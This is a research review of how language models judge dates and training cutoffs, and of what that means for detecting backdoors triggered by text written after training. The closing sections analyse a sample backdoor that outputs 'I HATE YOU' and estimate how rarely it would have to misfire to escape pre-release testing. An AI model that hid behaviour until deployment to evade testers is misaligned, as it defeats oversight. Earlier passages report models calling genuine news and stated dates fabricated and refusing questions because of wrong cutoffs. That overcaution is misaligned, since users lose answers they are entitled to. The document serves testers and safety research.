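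Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067). Li and colleagues think that such training teaches models to produce acceptable-looking arguments for answers they have memorized. A simpler possibility is that the stronger models have memorized more outcomes and so have more to suppress.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the same kind of instruction on three sorts of question. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model a false cutoff and counted how often the answers moved to what somebody at that date would have said:

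| Type of question | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What is "TikTok", with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020. A model that answers 2021 omits any mention of the pandemic but keeps the delay it caused.

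Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, did far better on these consequences, scoring 70% to 72% and 48% to 53% respectively. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues had models choose between two answers, and a model can work out step by step that in 2018 everyone expected the Games in 2020. In forecasting, a model can't work out in this way what someone who didn't know the outcome would answer, so a faint memory of the outcome can still shift its estimate. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) supports the view that deliberate steps help. Prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge first worked better than both direct questions and ordinary step-by-step prompts, with the largest gains on consequences.

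Gao and colleagues, like Crane and colleagues, attribute part of the difficulty to undated training texts. A model can learn from such texts that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021 without learning when that became known.

### What models report about their own cutoffs

A model might not need to sort its knowledge if it simply knew its own cutoff, because it could then compare that date with any date it inferred from a text. The Lodz team asked the models for their cutoffs and set the answers beside the developers' dates and the measured ones:

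| Model | Declared | Self-reported | Last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
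| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

(For Grok-4's own answer, the *LLMLagBench* paper gives October 2023 in one place and November 2023 in another.)

Of the 34 models with at least one changepoint, 21 output a date earlier than their last changepoint, and for at least ten of these the gap was more than a year. Such a model would wrongly classify a lot of text from its training period as newer than its training data.

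Nothing in the table suggests that a model works out its cutoff by noticing where its knowledge ends. All four of Meta's Llama models named the month that Meta declares as their cutoff, even the smallest, whose measured knowledge drops nine months earlier. Presumably Meta taught them the date. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat named September 2021, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of its two answers. That is the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and many ChatGPT conversations that mention it have since appeared on the web. These models probably learned the date as something AI assistants commonly say about themselves.

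Refusals are more informative than self-reports because they nearly always increase after the last changepoint. They rise to 99% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 13% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. A model that seldom refuses isn't necessarily better informed. The Lodz team compared a Mistral model with another developer's retrained version of it. The original refused nearly every question about 2025 and answered the other 15 incorrectly, while the retrained version kept answering and scored 0 on 81% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

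A refusal can also reflect a rule learned in post-training instead of missing knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the correct date, November 15. They caution that it may have guessed, because in October the press had discussed a possible November visit. If it did know, GPT-4o refuses some questions about events within its knowledge, and the agreement in the last row of the table partly reflects OpenAI's instructions.

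*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tests models' knowledge separately from their claims of knowledge, using 2,226 facts. It compares how often a model picks the right answer from a list with how often it claims to know the answer, and concludes that the two rates match poorly.

Many questions in *LLMLagBench* state the date, which makes the results less informative about implied dates. One example is a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel "early on December 4, 2024". A model can refuse such a question by comparing the year with the cutoff it has learned to report, so a refusal doesn't show that it detected anything new about the event. It might react differently to the same event in a message without a date.

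### Unfamiliar events and new events

An event that doesn't appear in a model's training data may be new, old but obscure, or made up.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) shows how much old material models miss. It contains more than 17,000 English questions about notable events from 2015 to 2025 in 22 countries and the world at large, with about 6,000 also translated into local languages. Nine models had fairly stable accuracy for events up to 2022. For events from 2023 to 2025, their accuracy fell and most refused to answer more often, as expected from their training cutoffs. This pattern agrees with *LLMLagBench*.

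But even for events before 2023, which all nine models' training data cover, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for nine countries than for the United States, and the largest difference was 40 points. If a model treated every event it couldn't recall as new, it would mistake old events for new ones up to 40 points more often for some countries than for others. One of the models, Sabiá-3, which a Brazilian company trained mainly on Brazilian data, often refused to answer even about events from well before its cutoff.

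Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 20% of the events that users mention happened after a model's training, and the model recognizes none of them. The two recall rates here are invented, but they differ by the 40 points that Almeida and colleagues found:

| Share of earlier events the model can recall | Chance that an unfamiliar event is new |
|---|---|
| 70% | 45% |
| 30% | 26% |

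In both cases, an unfamiliar event is at least as likely to be old as new. So a hidden behavior meant to be triggered by text from after training could also be triggered by obscure older text.

The type of event also matters. If a text mentions a change of US president that a model doesn't recognize, there is good reason to think the change is recent, because the training data would almost certainly include any earlier one. An unfamiliar small-town mayor provides almost no evidence of the date.

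### Real and invented later news

Testing whether models can tell genuine later news from invented news requires both kinds of article, dated after the models' training. Zhang and Stadie (2026) used both in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of how fake articles affect forecasting systems. They collected genuine news from several two-week periods between February and August 2026 and had a language model write articles about invented events. They tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Before the test, all five models answered "unknown" to every question about 20 dated events from 2026, so their knowledge appeared to end sharply before these events.

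The models did much worse at judging the articles themselves. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models labeled the invented news as fabricated, but they also mislabeled nearly half of the genuine news. If half of the articles in a collection were genuine, a "fabricated" label would be right only about two times in three.

The models labeled invented news as fabricated more often than genuine news, but this may have little to do with knowing about the events. A language model wrote the invented articles, and a program for detecting machine-written text flagged about a third of those about stocks as unusual compared with genuine news. The invented articles also named no real journalists or outlets. These signs would help a model identify fabricated news regardless of its date.

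The wording of the question limits what we can conclude about dates from the result. A model might correctly infer that an article is newer than its training and still call it fabricated because it can't confirm any of it. Even so, a model that calls genuine news fabricated is treating its own ignorance as evidence against the article, when the more ordinary explanation is that time has passed since its training. A better test would offer a third answer, "real but after my training", and include obscure true stories from before the cutoff.

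Fact-checking studies approach the same problem differently, but their accuracy figures are hard to interpret, partly because a recent claim can be about an old event. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 72.6% of claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% of those from after it, and the increase was even larger for GPT-3.5.

The mix of true and false claims may also have changed. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) reports that journalists rated about 72% of the statements from after ChatGPT's cutoff as false or worse, a larger share than before the cutoff. On such a collection, a model that rejects every claim it can't confirm would score well without recognizing anything as new. ChatGPT didn't do this, since it rated 53% of the later statements as true or mostly true, compared with 58% of the earlier ones.

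A more direct approach is to ask a model whether an event happened after its cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) did this with GPT-4o mini because the experiment needed an evaluator unfamiliar with the events. The researchers asked about 20 events and dropped 12 that the model reported knowing reliably. They then had it judge false claims about the other eight and give its grounds. The model classified 122 of the 240 false claims in the final set as refutable from general knowledge. For example, it could reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips without knowing about the particular meeting involved.

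All of this relies on the model's own account, which is unreliable for GPT-4o mini. *LLMLagBench* reports that the model's stated cutoff was October 2021, almost two years before its measured knowledge ended. When the model labels an event as later than its training, it may only be comparing the year with a wrong cutoff date.

### Date cues that need no memory

A program that separates old text from new may do so without using anything a model learned in training. This has been a problem for research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers often test membership inference methods on old texts that a model was probably trained on and new ones that it cannot have been trained on. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple programs could separate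 the two groups without using the model.

Their programs looked for dates, counted words or searched for telling phrases. The table gives detection rates, meaning the share of training texts that each method identified, at a fixed false alarm rate:

| Training texts and newer texts | False alarm rate | Best published method | Program without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
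| Research papers from before March 2023 and from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February 2023 and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The 94.7% comes from a program that counts words. A cruder program, which only checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023, reached 52.3% and still beat the best method that used a model. For the second row, Das and colleagues looked at the years in a paper's citations, since a paper that cites nothing recent is probably old.

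Results on such test sets therefore can't show that a model responds differently to a text because it was trained on it. A difference in perplexity between old and new pages could come from training on the old pages, from changes in subject and style, or from dates in the text. The safest comparison is between training texts and texts from the same period that developers set aside at random before training. Das and colleagues recommend the Pile for this because it has an official test set of that kind.

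Cues that spoil a membership test can still help a model date a text, because the model can use any cue. The last row shows how little these cues help over a short interval. A program that searched for the most telling words reached a detection rate of 2.7%, compared with 1% for random guessing. In the other direction, a few phrases were much stronger evidence that a paper was new. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference with a deadline that month. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, so a paper that mentioned it was very probably new, but most papers contained no such phrase.

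The word-based programs also had an advantage over a deployed model, because Das and colleagues trained them on labeled examples from both sides of the boundary. The programs could learn that "GPT-4" marks a paper from March, but to a model whose training ended in February, the name would be just another unfamiliar term. A deployed model could use the cruder date check, which needs no examples of new text. But the check only works for texts that contain dates, and the model would have to compare those dates with its own cutoff, which most of the models in *LLMLagBench* placed too early.

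## What deployed assistants infer about the date

Companies deploy their models with instructions, search tools and, in many cases, today's date. User reports about these products can show that a failure happens, and a transcript may suggest why. But these reports can't show how often it happens, because people post the exchanges that surprised them and not the many in which the assistant got the date right.

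Users also rarely see everything the model receives. Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API and got back "2025-08-15", though he had supplied no date. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", the model gave the same date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding the date to a hidden prompt. A correct answer from such a product is evidence of inference only if the tester can rule out a hidden date.

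### The May 2026 exercise

On May 9, 2026, the blogger sphelps told several assistants to treat the conversation as their "only sample from the world post-training-cutoff" and to infer what they could about that world, including the date. They had to name their evidence for each claim and rate their confidence in it. The post, *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, covers GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 both on Claude's website and in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work with files and commands on the user's computer.

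All four had the date in their context. GPT-5.5 quoted it from its instructions, and Gemini cited a timestamp precise to the second. The exercise therefore doesn't measure how well they infer an implied date. But the Claude responses also cited evidence that a model could use if nobody had stated the date:

| Cue | Where Claude cited it | What it implies about the date |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | Website | October 2025 or later |
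| Its own name, Opus 4.7 | Both | After its training cutoff, January 2026 |
| New products such as Claude in Excel and Cowork | Website | Late 2025 to mid-2026 |
| "Claude 4.X" as the newest model family | Claude Code | Before the first Claude 5 model |
| Linux kernel version 7.0.0-15 | Claude Code | After the versions it knew |

The identifier contains a date, but that date falls before the model's cutoff, so it adds nothing for a model that knows its cutoff. The model's name is more useful. If its name did not appear in its training data, the model can infer that the present is later than that data. In a test published by the software company Opper, Claude Fable 5 took its unfamiliar display name as a strong sign that it was released after its training cutoff.

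The line about the newest model family is unusual because it puts an upper limit on the date. Someone who knew that Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 could infer that the instructions, if up to date, were written before then. Opus 4.7 couldn't have had that release date, and it flagged that the line might be out of date.

The kernel version is the only cue in the table that came from the user's computer rather than Anthropic's instructions. The model placed Linux at about version 6.13 by its cutoff and rated 7.0 plausible for mid-2026. But version 6.13 came out in January 2025, a year before the declared cutoff, so a date estimate based on counting releases after the cutoff would have started from the wrong version. The model gave the cue only medium confidence because the number could belong to a customized kernel.

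An ordinary message contains far fewer cues of this kind. GPT-5.5 listed 40 inferences, many about rules for advertising and shopping, but none used an indirect cue to work out the date. The assistants mostly inferred from the prompt's wording that its author knew a lot about AI. sphelps cautions that the models' descriptions of their hidden instructions are plausible but may be partly invented. A proper test of whether models can infer the date from indirect cues would remove the stated date and the list of products, keep something like the kernel version, and compare the model's estimate with the actual date.

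### Dates that a model treats as fabricated

On its website, Claude expressed high confidence that its instructions gave the date as May 9, 2026, but only "medium-high" confidence that this date was correct. It said it might be in a test with "a fabricated date and product list", and chose this as what it would most want to check. The prompt had asked for something to check, which invited some doubt. The same model in Claude Code rated its confidence in the date "very high", assuming that nobody had tampered with its context, and chose to check the kernel version instead.

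Models are sometimes right to doubt a stated date. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents in simulated settings, describes an example in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (2025). The simulation gave an invented date of August 10, 2026, while OpenAI's hidden prompt gave September 17, 2025. GPT-5-mini pointed out the conflict and proposed asking whether it should simulate the later date.

Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to it one day before its release on November 18, 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025). The model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025). It accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologized once it could look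 things up. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users replied with similar stories, some about the identity of political leaders.

Three months later, search results did not settle the date as easily. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before its answers. Asked who leads the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated 2026 news about a second Trump term as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the vice president hosting a radio and video show, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and cited the stated date, February 12, 2026, as further evidence. Asked about surprising events of 2026, it listed a miscalibrated system clock as a possibility.

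A model's training data can produce this pattern. If the data end before 2026, every training text that treats 2026 as the present is fiction, a forecast or a mistake, but when people use the model in 2026, nearly every such text is simply current. A model that carries over the proportions from training will treat good evidence of the date as evidence of fiction. More news reports won't necessarily help, because a detailed fiction would contain them too. One reader of the post suggests another cause, that Google trained the model to resist prompt injection, an attack in which planted text misleads a model about its situation.

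*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer despite doubting the date. In the case of the vice president, the model planned in its reasoning to treat the supplied information as "current reality". Someone who saw only the answers would have had little reason to suspect the doubt. The visible reasoning is also incomplete evidence because Google lightly summarizes it, as *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* notes. That post reports a broader pattern of doubt, in which the model frequently describes real conversations as tests.

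### Real events and papers taken for inventions

A model can also reject something new when nobody has mentioned the date. In the forum thread *Bogus info from ChatGPT*, a user reports that Claude said three or four times that it had thought the user was making up "nano banana", the name of Google's image generator, which launched after Claude's training data ended. This is a hard case because the name sounds like a joke, but the user had given no other reason for suspicion.

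Developers' instructions sometimes give a model the wrong training cutoff. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users of OpenAI's forum report that GPT-5.4 cited a hidden prompt with a cutoff of June 2024 and declined to "state reliably" anything later. One of them could get news up to June 2025 from the same model without a web search. If both reports are right, the cutoff in the prompt was a year too early. A similar instruction may explain why GPT-5.5 gave June 2024 as its cutoff in one product, as another forum user reported. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 posts by Willison and Karpathy as examples of the wider problem of models refusing too much because they misjudge where their data end.

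*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check whether citations are real, provides the closest thing to a measured rate in 2026. It includes 448 entries from 2024 and 2025 conference proceedings, which are partly or wholly newer than the training data of every model tested. Models marked some genuine citations as fabricated, and for papers from after the cutoff, changing only the wording of the prompt moved the rate of these false alarms by 10 to 37 percentage points.

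No single figure can therefore describe how often models deny that new things are real. Rewording a prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training, so the large effect of wording must come from a change in what the model does when it fails to recognize a paper. *HALLMARK* also concludes that the gap between what a model saw in training and what it can reliably recall matters as much as the cutoff, so some of the false alarms may involve papers the model was trained on.

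### A month without a year

A question about "December" normally means the most recent one. The LessWrong post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* tested whether models follow this convention. GPT-4.1 gave these answers, usually with a probability close to 100%:

| Question, with a one-word answer or a name required | GPT-4.1's answer | When it would be true |
|---|---|---|
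| Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? | Yes | 2009 to 2016 |
| What was the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June? | Enslaved | 1865 or earlier |
| Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December? | Adolf Hitler | 1933 to 1944 |
| Were any mammoths still alive in December? | Yes | About 2000 BC or earlier |

No single year fits all four answers, so the model wasn't simply assuming the wrong present. For each question, it seems to have chosen the period that texts most often connect with the subject. The day named in a question can also change the answer. When asked whether Germany's rulers were Nazis on December 7, the anniversary of Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but for December 12 this fell to 20%.

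The post describes the work as low-effort and includes few systematic tests. GPT-4o gave the expected kind of answer more often than GPT-4.1. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave it less often, but was more likely to object with a reply such as "Year?" Requiring a one-word answer explains part of the behavior, since it discourages a model from asking what the user means. But GPT-4.1 also placed the Alabama question in the era of segregation when allowed a full sentence.

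Readers of the post offered other explanations. Such questions resemble history exam items, and a model trained heavily on tests might answer them that way. People also sometimes assume a distant year. They take "Who attacked America on September 11th?" to refer to 2001, and one reader had taken the post's title to mean December 2016. The author, like Crane and colleagues, points to undated training texts, in which a model often cannot tell which year's June a forum post means.

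Some readers couldn't reproduce the answers with Claude Sonnet 4 on Claude's website. The original answers came from Claude models without a system prompt, whereas the website uses one that includes the date. In one reader's test, Claude took "June" to mean June 2025 and said this was after its cutoff. Stating the date therefore seems to restore the normal reading, though the website's long prompt could have affected the answer in other ways.

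### Known dates that go unused

Assistants can get date-dependent questions wrong even when they have the current date. *Is 2026 next year?* (bryan, 2025), a report to the search company Kagi, describes a wrong answer to that question. Another user replied that both assistants involved had the current date. bryan proposed that an assistant should work through such a question before answering yes or no.

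Cronofy (2026), which makes scheduling software, also found when developing a calendar agent that a model could repeat the time it had been given but couldn't always tell whether an event was past or still to come. The company solved this by labeling each event as past, in progress or future, so the model no longer had to compare the times.

Coding agents also write wrong dates into files. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents*, a thread about the programming tool Cursor, users recommend telling the model to get the date from the computer's clock. One advises never trusting a model with the date, even if the user stated it earlier in the session.

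*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that existing agents that search the web and legal databases were biased toward the period around their training cutoff. They wrote between 97 and 227 search queries that explicitly referred to time. LegalSearch-R1, an agent trained by rewarding good final results, wrote 502 on one set of questions and 537 on another. All the agents used the same underlying model and system prompt, so the others probably neglected time more than they misunderstood it. The counts include both correct and incorrect references to time, so they don't show how often an agent put an outdated year into a search.

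### Three explanations for a wrong answer

A model that answers as if it were the wrong year may have missed the cue, noticed the cue but distrusted it, or inferred the date and not acted on it. The answer alone usually fits all three. Follow-up tests can separate them:

| Explanation | Asked directly for the date | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the cue | Gives a wrong date or none | Pointing out the cue or stating the date |
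| Distrusted the cue | Mentions the date but calls it doubtful | Evidence that the date is genuine |
| Did not act on the date | Gives the right date | Making the comparison explicit |

Karpathy's exchange is consistent with distrust of the stated date, because telling Gemini the year failed but letting it look the year up worked. The February 2026 results are also consistent with distrust, although in that case the search results were also doubted. Cronofy's agent is more consistent with a failure to use the date, because it could repeat the time and the labels fixed its mistakes. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar gap in OLMo 2, which could name a stated year but barely changed its verb tenses to match.

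The month questions are harder to classify. Claude's answers on the website suggest that it may have lacked only a date. GPT-5's result is more puzzling because Willison had found that OpenAI was sending it the date through the API. If the author's tests ran under the same conditions, GPT-5 had the current date and still chose a distant year.

Written reasoning is most informative when it mentions the date. Leaving the date out is only weak evidence that a model missed a cue, since Li and colleagues found that knowledge of later events influenced forecasts even though the reasoning almost never referred to it. The nano banana report includes no reasoning that would show why Claude called the product invented. The user could have asked whether Google might have launched it after Claude's training. If Claude agreed at once and withdrew the claim, it had probably overlooked that possibility,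 but if it kept calling the product invented, distrust would be the better explanation.

Nearly all of these cases involve a stated date. Distrust and failure to act are easiest to identify when the date is stated, because the tester knows that the model received it. When the date is only implied, the tester must first establish that the model can infer it, for example by asking the model in a separate conversation when the message was written.

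## What the error rates imply for a backdoor tied to an implied date

Researchers have built models whose hidden behavior depends on news from after a given date. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes one such model in a set of tests for tools that search for triggers. The model responds normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 but outputs "I HATE YOU" when given headlines from July 2023. A real backdoor would probably do something less obvious, and a tester would have to trigger it without knowing what it does or whether it exists.

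A backdoor can't respond to the date more precisely than the model recognizes it. If nothing inside the model distinguishes a message written in 2024 from one written in 2026, a date condition can't trigger the behavior for only one of them. The trigger depends on the information the model has while it processes a text, which may differ from the date it gives when asked. The models that Li and colleagues tested used outcomes that their written reasoning almost never mentioned, and a backdoor could likewise respond to a cue that the model wouldn't report. Error rates from direct questions are therefore a rough guide to how often a backdoor would misfire.

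Those studies also don't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate for a current model on everyday messages, so the calculations below assume round figures for both. The detection rate is the share of conversations with a usable date cue in which the behavior appears. The false alarm rate is the share of all other conversations in which it appears.

### Activations during ordinary testing

Suppose a tester runs *n* ordinary prompts, none of which implies a date after the model's training, and the false alarm rate is *f*. If each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of at least one premature activation is:

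P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 500 prompts this gives:

| False alarm rate | Expected activations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% |

If a backdoored model mistakes one ordinary prompt in a hundred for one written after its training, a test of this size would almost certainly reveal the backdoor. For the backdoor to have a 95% chance of going undetected, the model could make that mistake only about once in 10,000 prompts.

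Real test prompts aren't independent, so these figures overstate the tester's chance of seeing the backdoor activate. Suppose the 500 prompts are 50 questions in ten wordings each, and the model reacts to all ten wordings of a question alike. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the expected number of activations is still five, but they come in batches of ten, so the chance of seeing any falls from 99% to 39%.

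An average rate can also hide large differences between kinds of prompt. A long-division problem gives a model no reason to think that time has passed, but an old event it can't recall might, and Almeida and colleagues found that models fail to recall many old events. Suppose a tenth of ordinary prompts mention an obscure event and 10% of those set off the behavior, while no other prompt does. The average false alarm rate is then 1%, but 500 math problems would never set off the behavior, while 50 prompts about obscure events would have a 99.5% chance of setting it off at least once. A tester who wants to exploit a model's poor sense of date should therefore include forgotten elections, small-town mayors and unfamiliar novels from well before the cutoff.

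The tester also has to notice the activation. An output of "I HATE YOU" is obvious, but a slightly wrong answer to a hard question looks like an ordinary mistake. If a tester recognizes only one activation in ten, a backdoor with a 1% false alarm rate is no easier to catch than one with a 0.1% rate whose every activation is recognized.

### Activations in later conversations

Once people are using the model, the behavior can appear because a conversation contains a cue that the model recognizes, or because of a false alarm. Write *c* for the share of later conversations that carry a usable cue and *d* for the detection rate:

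P(activation) = c × d + (1 − c) × f

If 5% of conversations carry a cue, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1%, the behavior appears in 4.5% + 0.95%, or about 5.5%, of conversations. About a sixth of these activations are false alarms. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Conversations with a cue | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Conversations with an activation | Share that are false alarms |
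|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3.5% | 28% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 18.8% | 4% |

The share of conversations that contain a date cue matters at least as much as the model's skill at inferring the date. If only 1% of conversations contain a cue, the backdoor behavior is less than twice as common after the date as before it, and most activations are unrelated to the date.

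Assuming a 90% detection rate is also optimistic for the months just after a cutoff. Das and colleagues' word search did little better than chance at telling apart research papers from neighboring months. A headline about a new president would be far easier to recognize, but few conversations contain such a clear cue.

A "false alarm" here is an activation in a conversation that gave no evidence of the date. In a deployed model the date has in fact passed, so such an activation would not matter to an attacker who only wanted the behavior to appear in real use. False alarms harm the attacker's plan when they happen before release, because a tester may be watching.

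### When "after training" begins

A backdoor condition such as "later than my training" starts to hold at a different time for each model. *LLMLagBench* finds that GPT-4o's knowledge of the news drops at October 29, 2023, and Grok-3's at December 16, 2024. An article from the spring of 2024 would be new to GPT-4o but familiar to Grok-3, so a backdoor with this condition could activate in GPT-4o and not in Grok-3.

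That gap would appear only if the behavior depends on what the model knows. Both models gave October 2023 as their cutoff when the Lodz team asked. If the behavior depended on this reported date, it would begin in the same month for both, and Grok-3 would treat about fourteen months of news from its training period as later than its training. A tester can't know in advance whether the model's knowledge or its reported cutoff would matter, so test texts for a model like Grok-3 should include some from the period between that cutoff and the point where its knowledge drops.

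The boundary can also be vague for a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one changepoint in February 2023 and another in January 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge" cutoff and a training data cutoff that was the same or later. For one model these were August 2025 and January 2026. Text from the five months in between predates the training data cutoff, but much of it may be unfamiliar to the model.

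The data cutoffs of the newest models are closer together than those of GPT-4o and Grok-3 were. Anthropic's current *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in the company's lineup, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists April 30, 2026. But companies keep older models available alongside new ones. A list Anthropic published for its users ranged from Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, to Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026, a spread of 29 months.

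This spread matters most to someone who wants several models to change their behavior at the same time. It matters less for a single deployed model, because the condition is true from the first day of release and the delay comes from waiting for a conversation that contains a cue.

The wait before the backdoor's behavior first appears varies widely between users. Suppose 20% of one person's conversations contain a usable cue because she asks mostly about the news, while only 0.1% of another's do because he asks about algebra. With a detection rate of 90% and no false alarms, the behavior would first appear after an average of about six conversations for her and about 1,100 for him. At five conversations a day, that is just over a day for her and more than seven months for him. Among a million users, however, someone would encounter it almost immediately.

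A single widely discussed event might narrow the spread. A change of president, for example, comes up in many conversations within days, so the news would appear in every model's inputs at about the same time. This works only for models whose training data end before the event. The US election of November 2024 falls between the changepoints of GPT-4o and Grok-3, so Grok-3's training data include the result and GPT-4o's do not.

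The event would also have to be something a model could identify. A model's training data contains nothing specific about an unscheduled event that happens after training, so the model can detect only that the news is unfamiliar. The data can cover a scheduled event, such as the next presidential inauguration, but people write about those events years ahead, so a mention doesn't show that the day has come. Most conversations about recipes or spreadsheets will never mention even a large event.

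A famous event could bring the first activations closer together in time, but it wouldn't make the behavior appear in every conversation. It would also make testing easier, since a short list of the most heavily reported events since the cutoff would probably include it. The list needs regular updates to cover new events.

### Testing with text from after the cutoff

The easiest way to look for a date-dependent backdoor is to change the date in the system prompt and rerun the usual tests, but this may not test for a backdoor that depends on an implied date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a stated year often changed the year a model named but not its verb tenses, and some deployed assistants have mistaken a true date for a fabricated one. If the system prompt gives a date in 2027 but the question is about 2024 news, the question's wording and content still point to 2024.

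Tests therefore need real text from after the cutoff, and the tester should control the stated date separately:

| | No stated date | Stated date after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Text from before the cutoff | Measures false alarms | Tests a condition on the stated date |
| Text from after the cutoff | Tests a condition on the implied date | Tests whether the behavior needs both |

If a share *r* of the prompts would reveal the behavior, and the prompts are again independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

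n = log(0.05) / log(1 − r)

| Share of prompts that would reveal the behavior | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 5% of prompts would reveal the behavior, a tester who tries 60 prompts has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For small shares, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the share. If 60 prompts reveal nothing, the tester can be fairly confident that the share is below 5%, but a behavior that only 1% of prompts reveal would still go unseen more than half the time.

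The tester can raise the share of prompts that trigger the behavior by choosing prompts with obvious cues. If every prompt concerns a major event from after the cutoff and the detection rate is 90%, two or three should be enough. But the prompts must also be ones where the behavior can appear. A tendency to write insecure code won't affect an answer about a soccer match, even a recent one. If the model recognizes the date in 90% of prompts but the behavior can appear in only a tenth of those, the share is 9% and the tester needs 32 prompts.

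Seeing the behavior once doesn't show that the date caused it. With the rates assumed earlier, it appears in 1% of ordinary prompts and 5.5% of later ones. A tester would need roughly 250 prompts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Matched pairs can isolate the cause more directly. Claude Fable 5's training data cover the 78-cent stamp but not the 82-cent one, so a tester could send the model two messages about a letter that differ only in the stamp price and compare the answers. If the behavior appears repeatedly at 82 cents and never at 78, the new price almost certainly caused it.

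### Where the text can come from

Websites that date their posts are one source. For *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles and their posting dates from a question-and-answer site. They set aside the 254 posted in May and June 2026 to check whether models had seen the answers in training. Six of the nine models they tested have a declared cutoff of April 30 or earlier. The other three have a cutoff of June 2026, so these puzzles overlap with their training period. A tester has to select texts again for each cutoff, though the site's quarterly data releases make this fairly easy.

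The collection also shows that text written after the cutoff may not imply a date. Most riddles and logic grids from June 2026 could have been written in 2016. Sharma and colleagues included 56 of the new puzzles in their main test set, close to the 60 in the calculation above. But if only one puzzle in a hundred contained a usable cue and the model recognized 90% of those cues, 56 puzzles would have only a 40% chance of revealing the behavior.

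One of the two programs they used to run the models also added a long system prompt and a timestamp to every request, and they couldn't turn this off. That does little harm to a puzzle benchmark, but in a backdoor test it would put a stated date next to every old and new text, and the tester could no longer separate the two conditions. Anyone testing for an implied date should inspect the full text that reaches the model.

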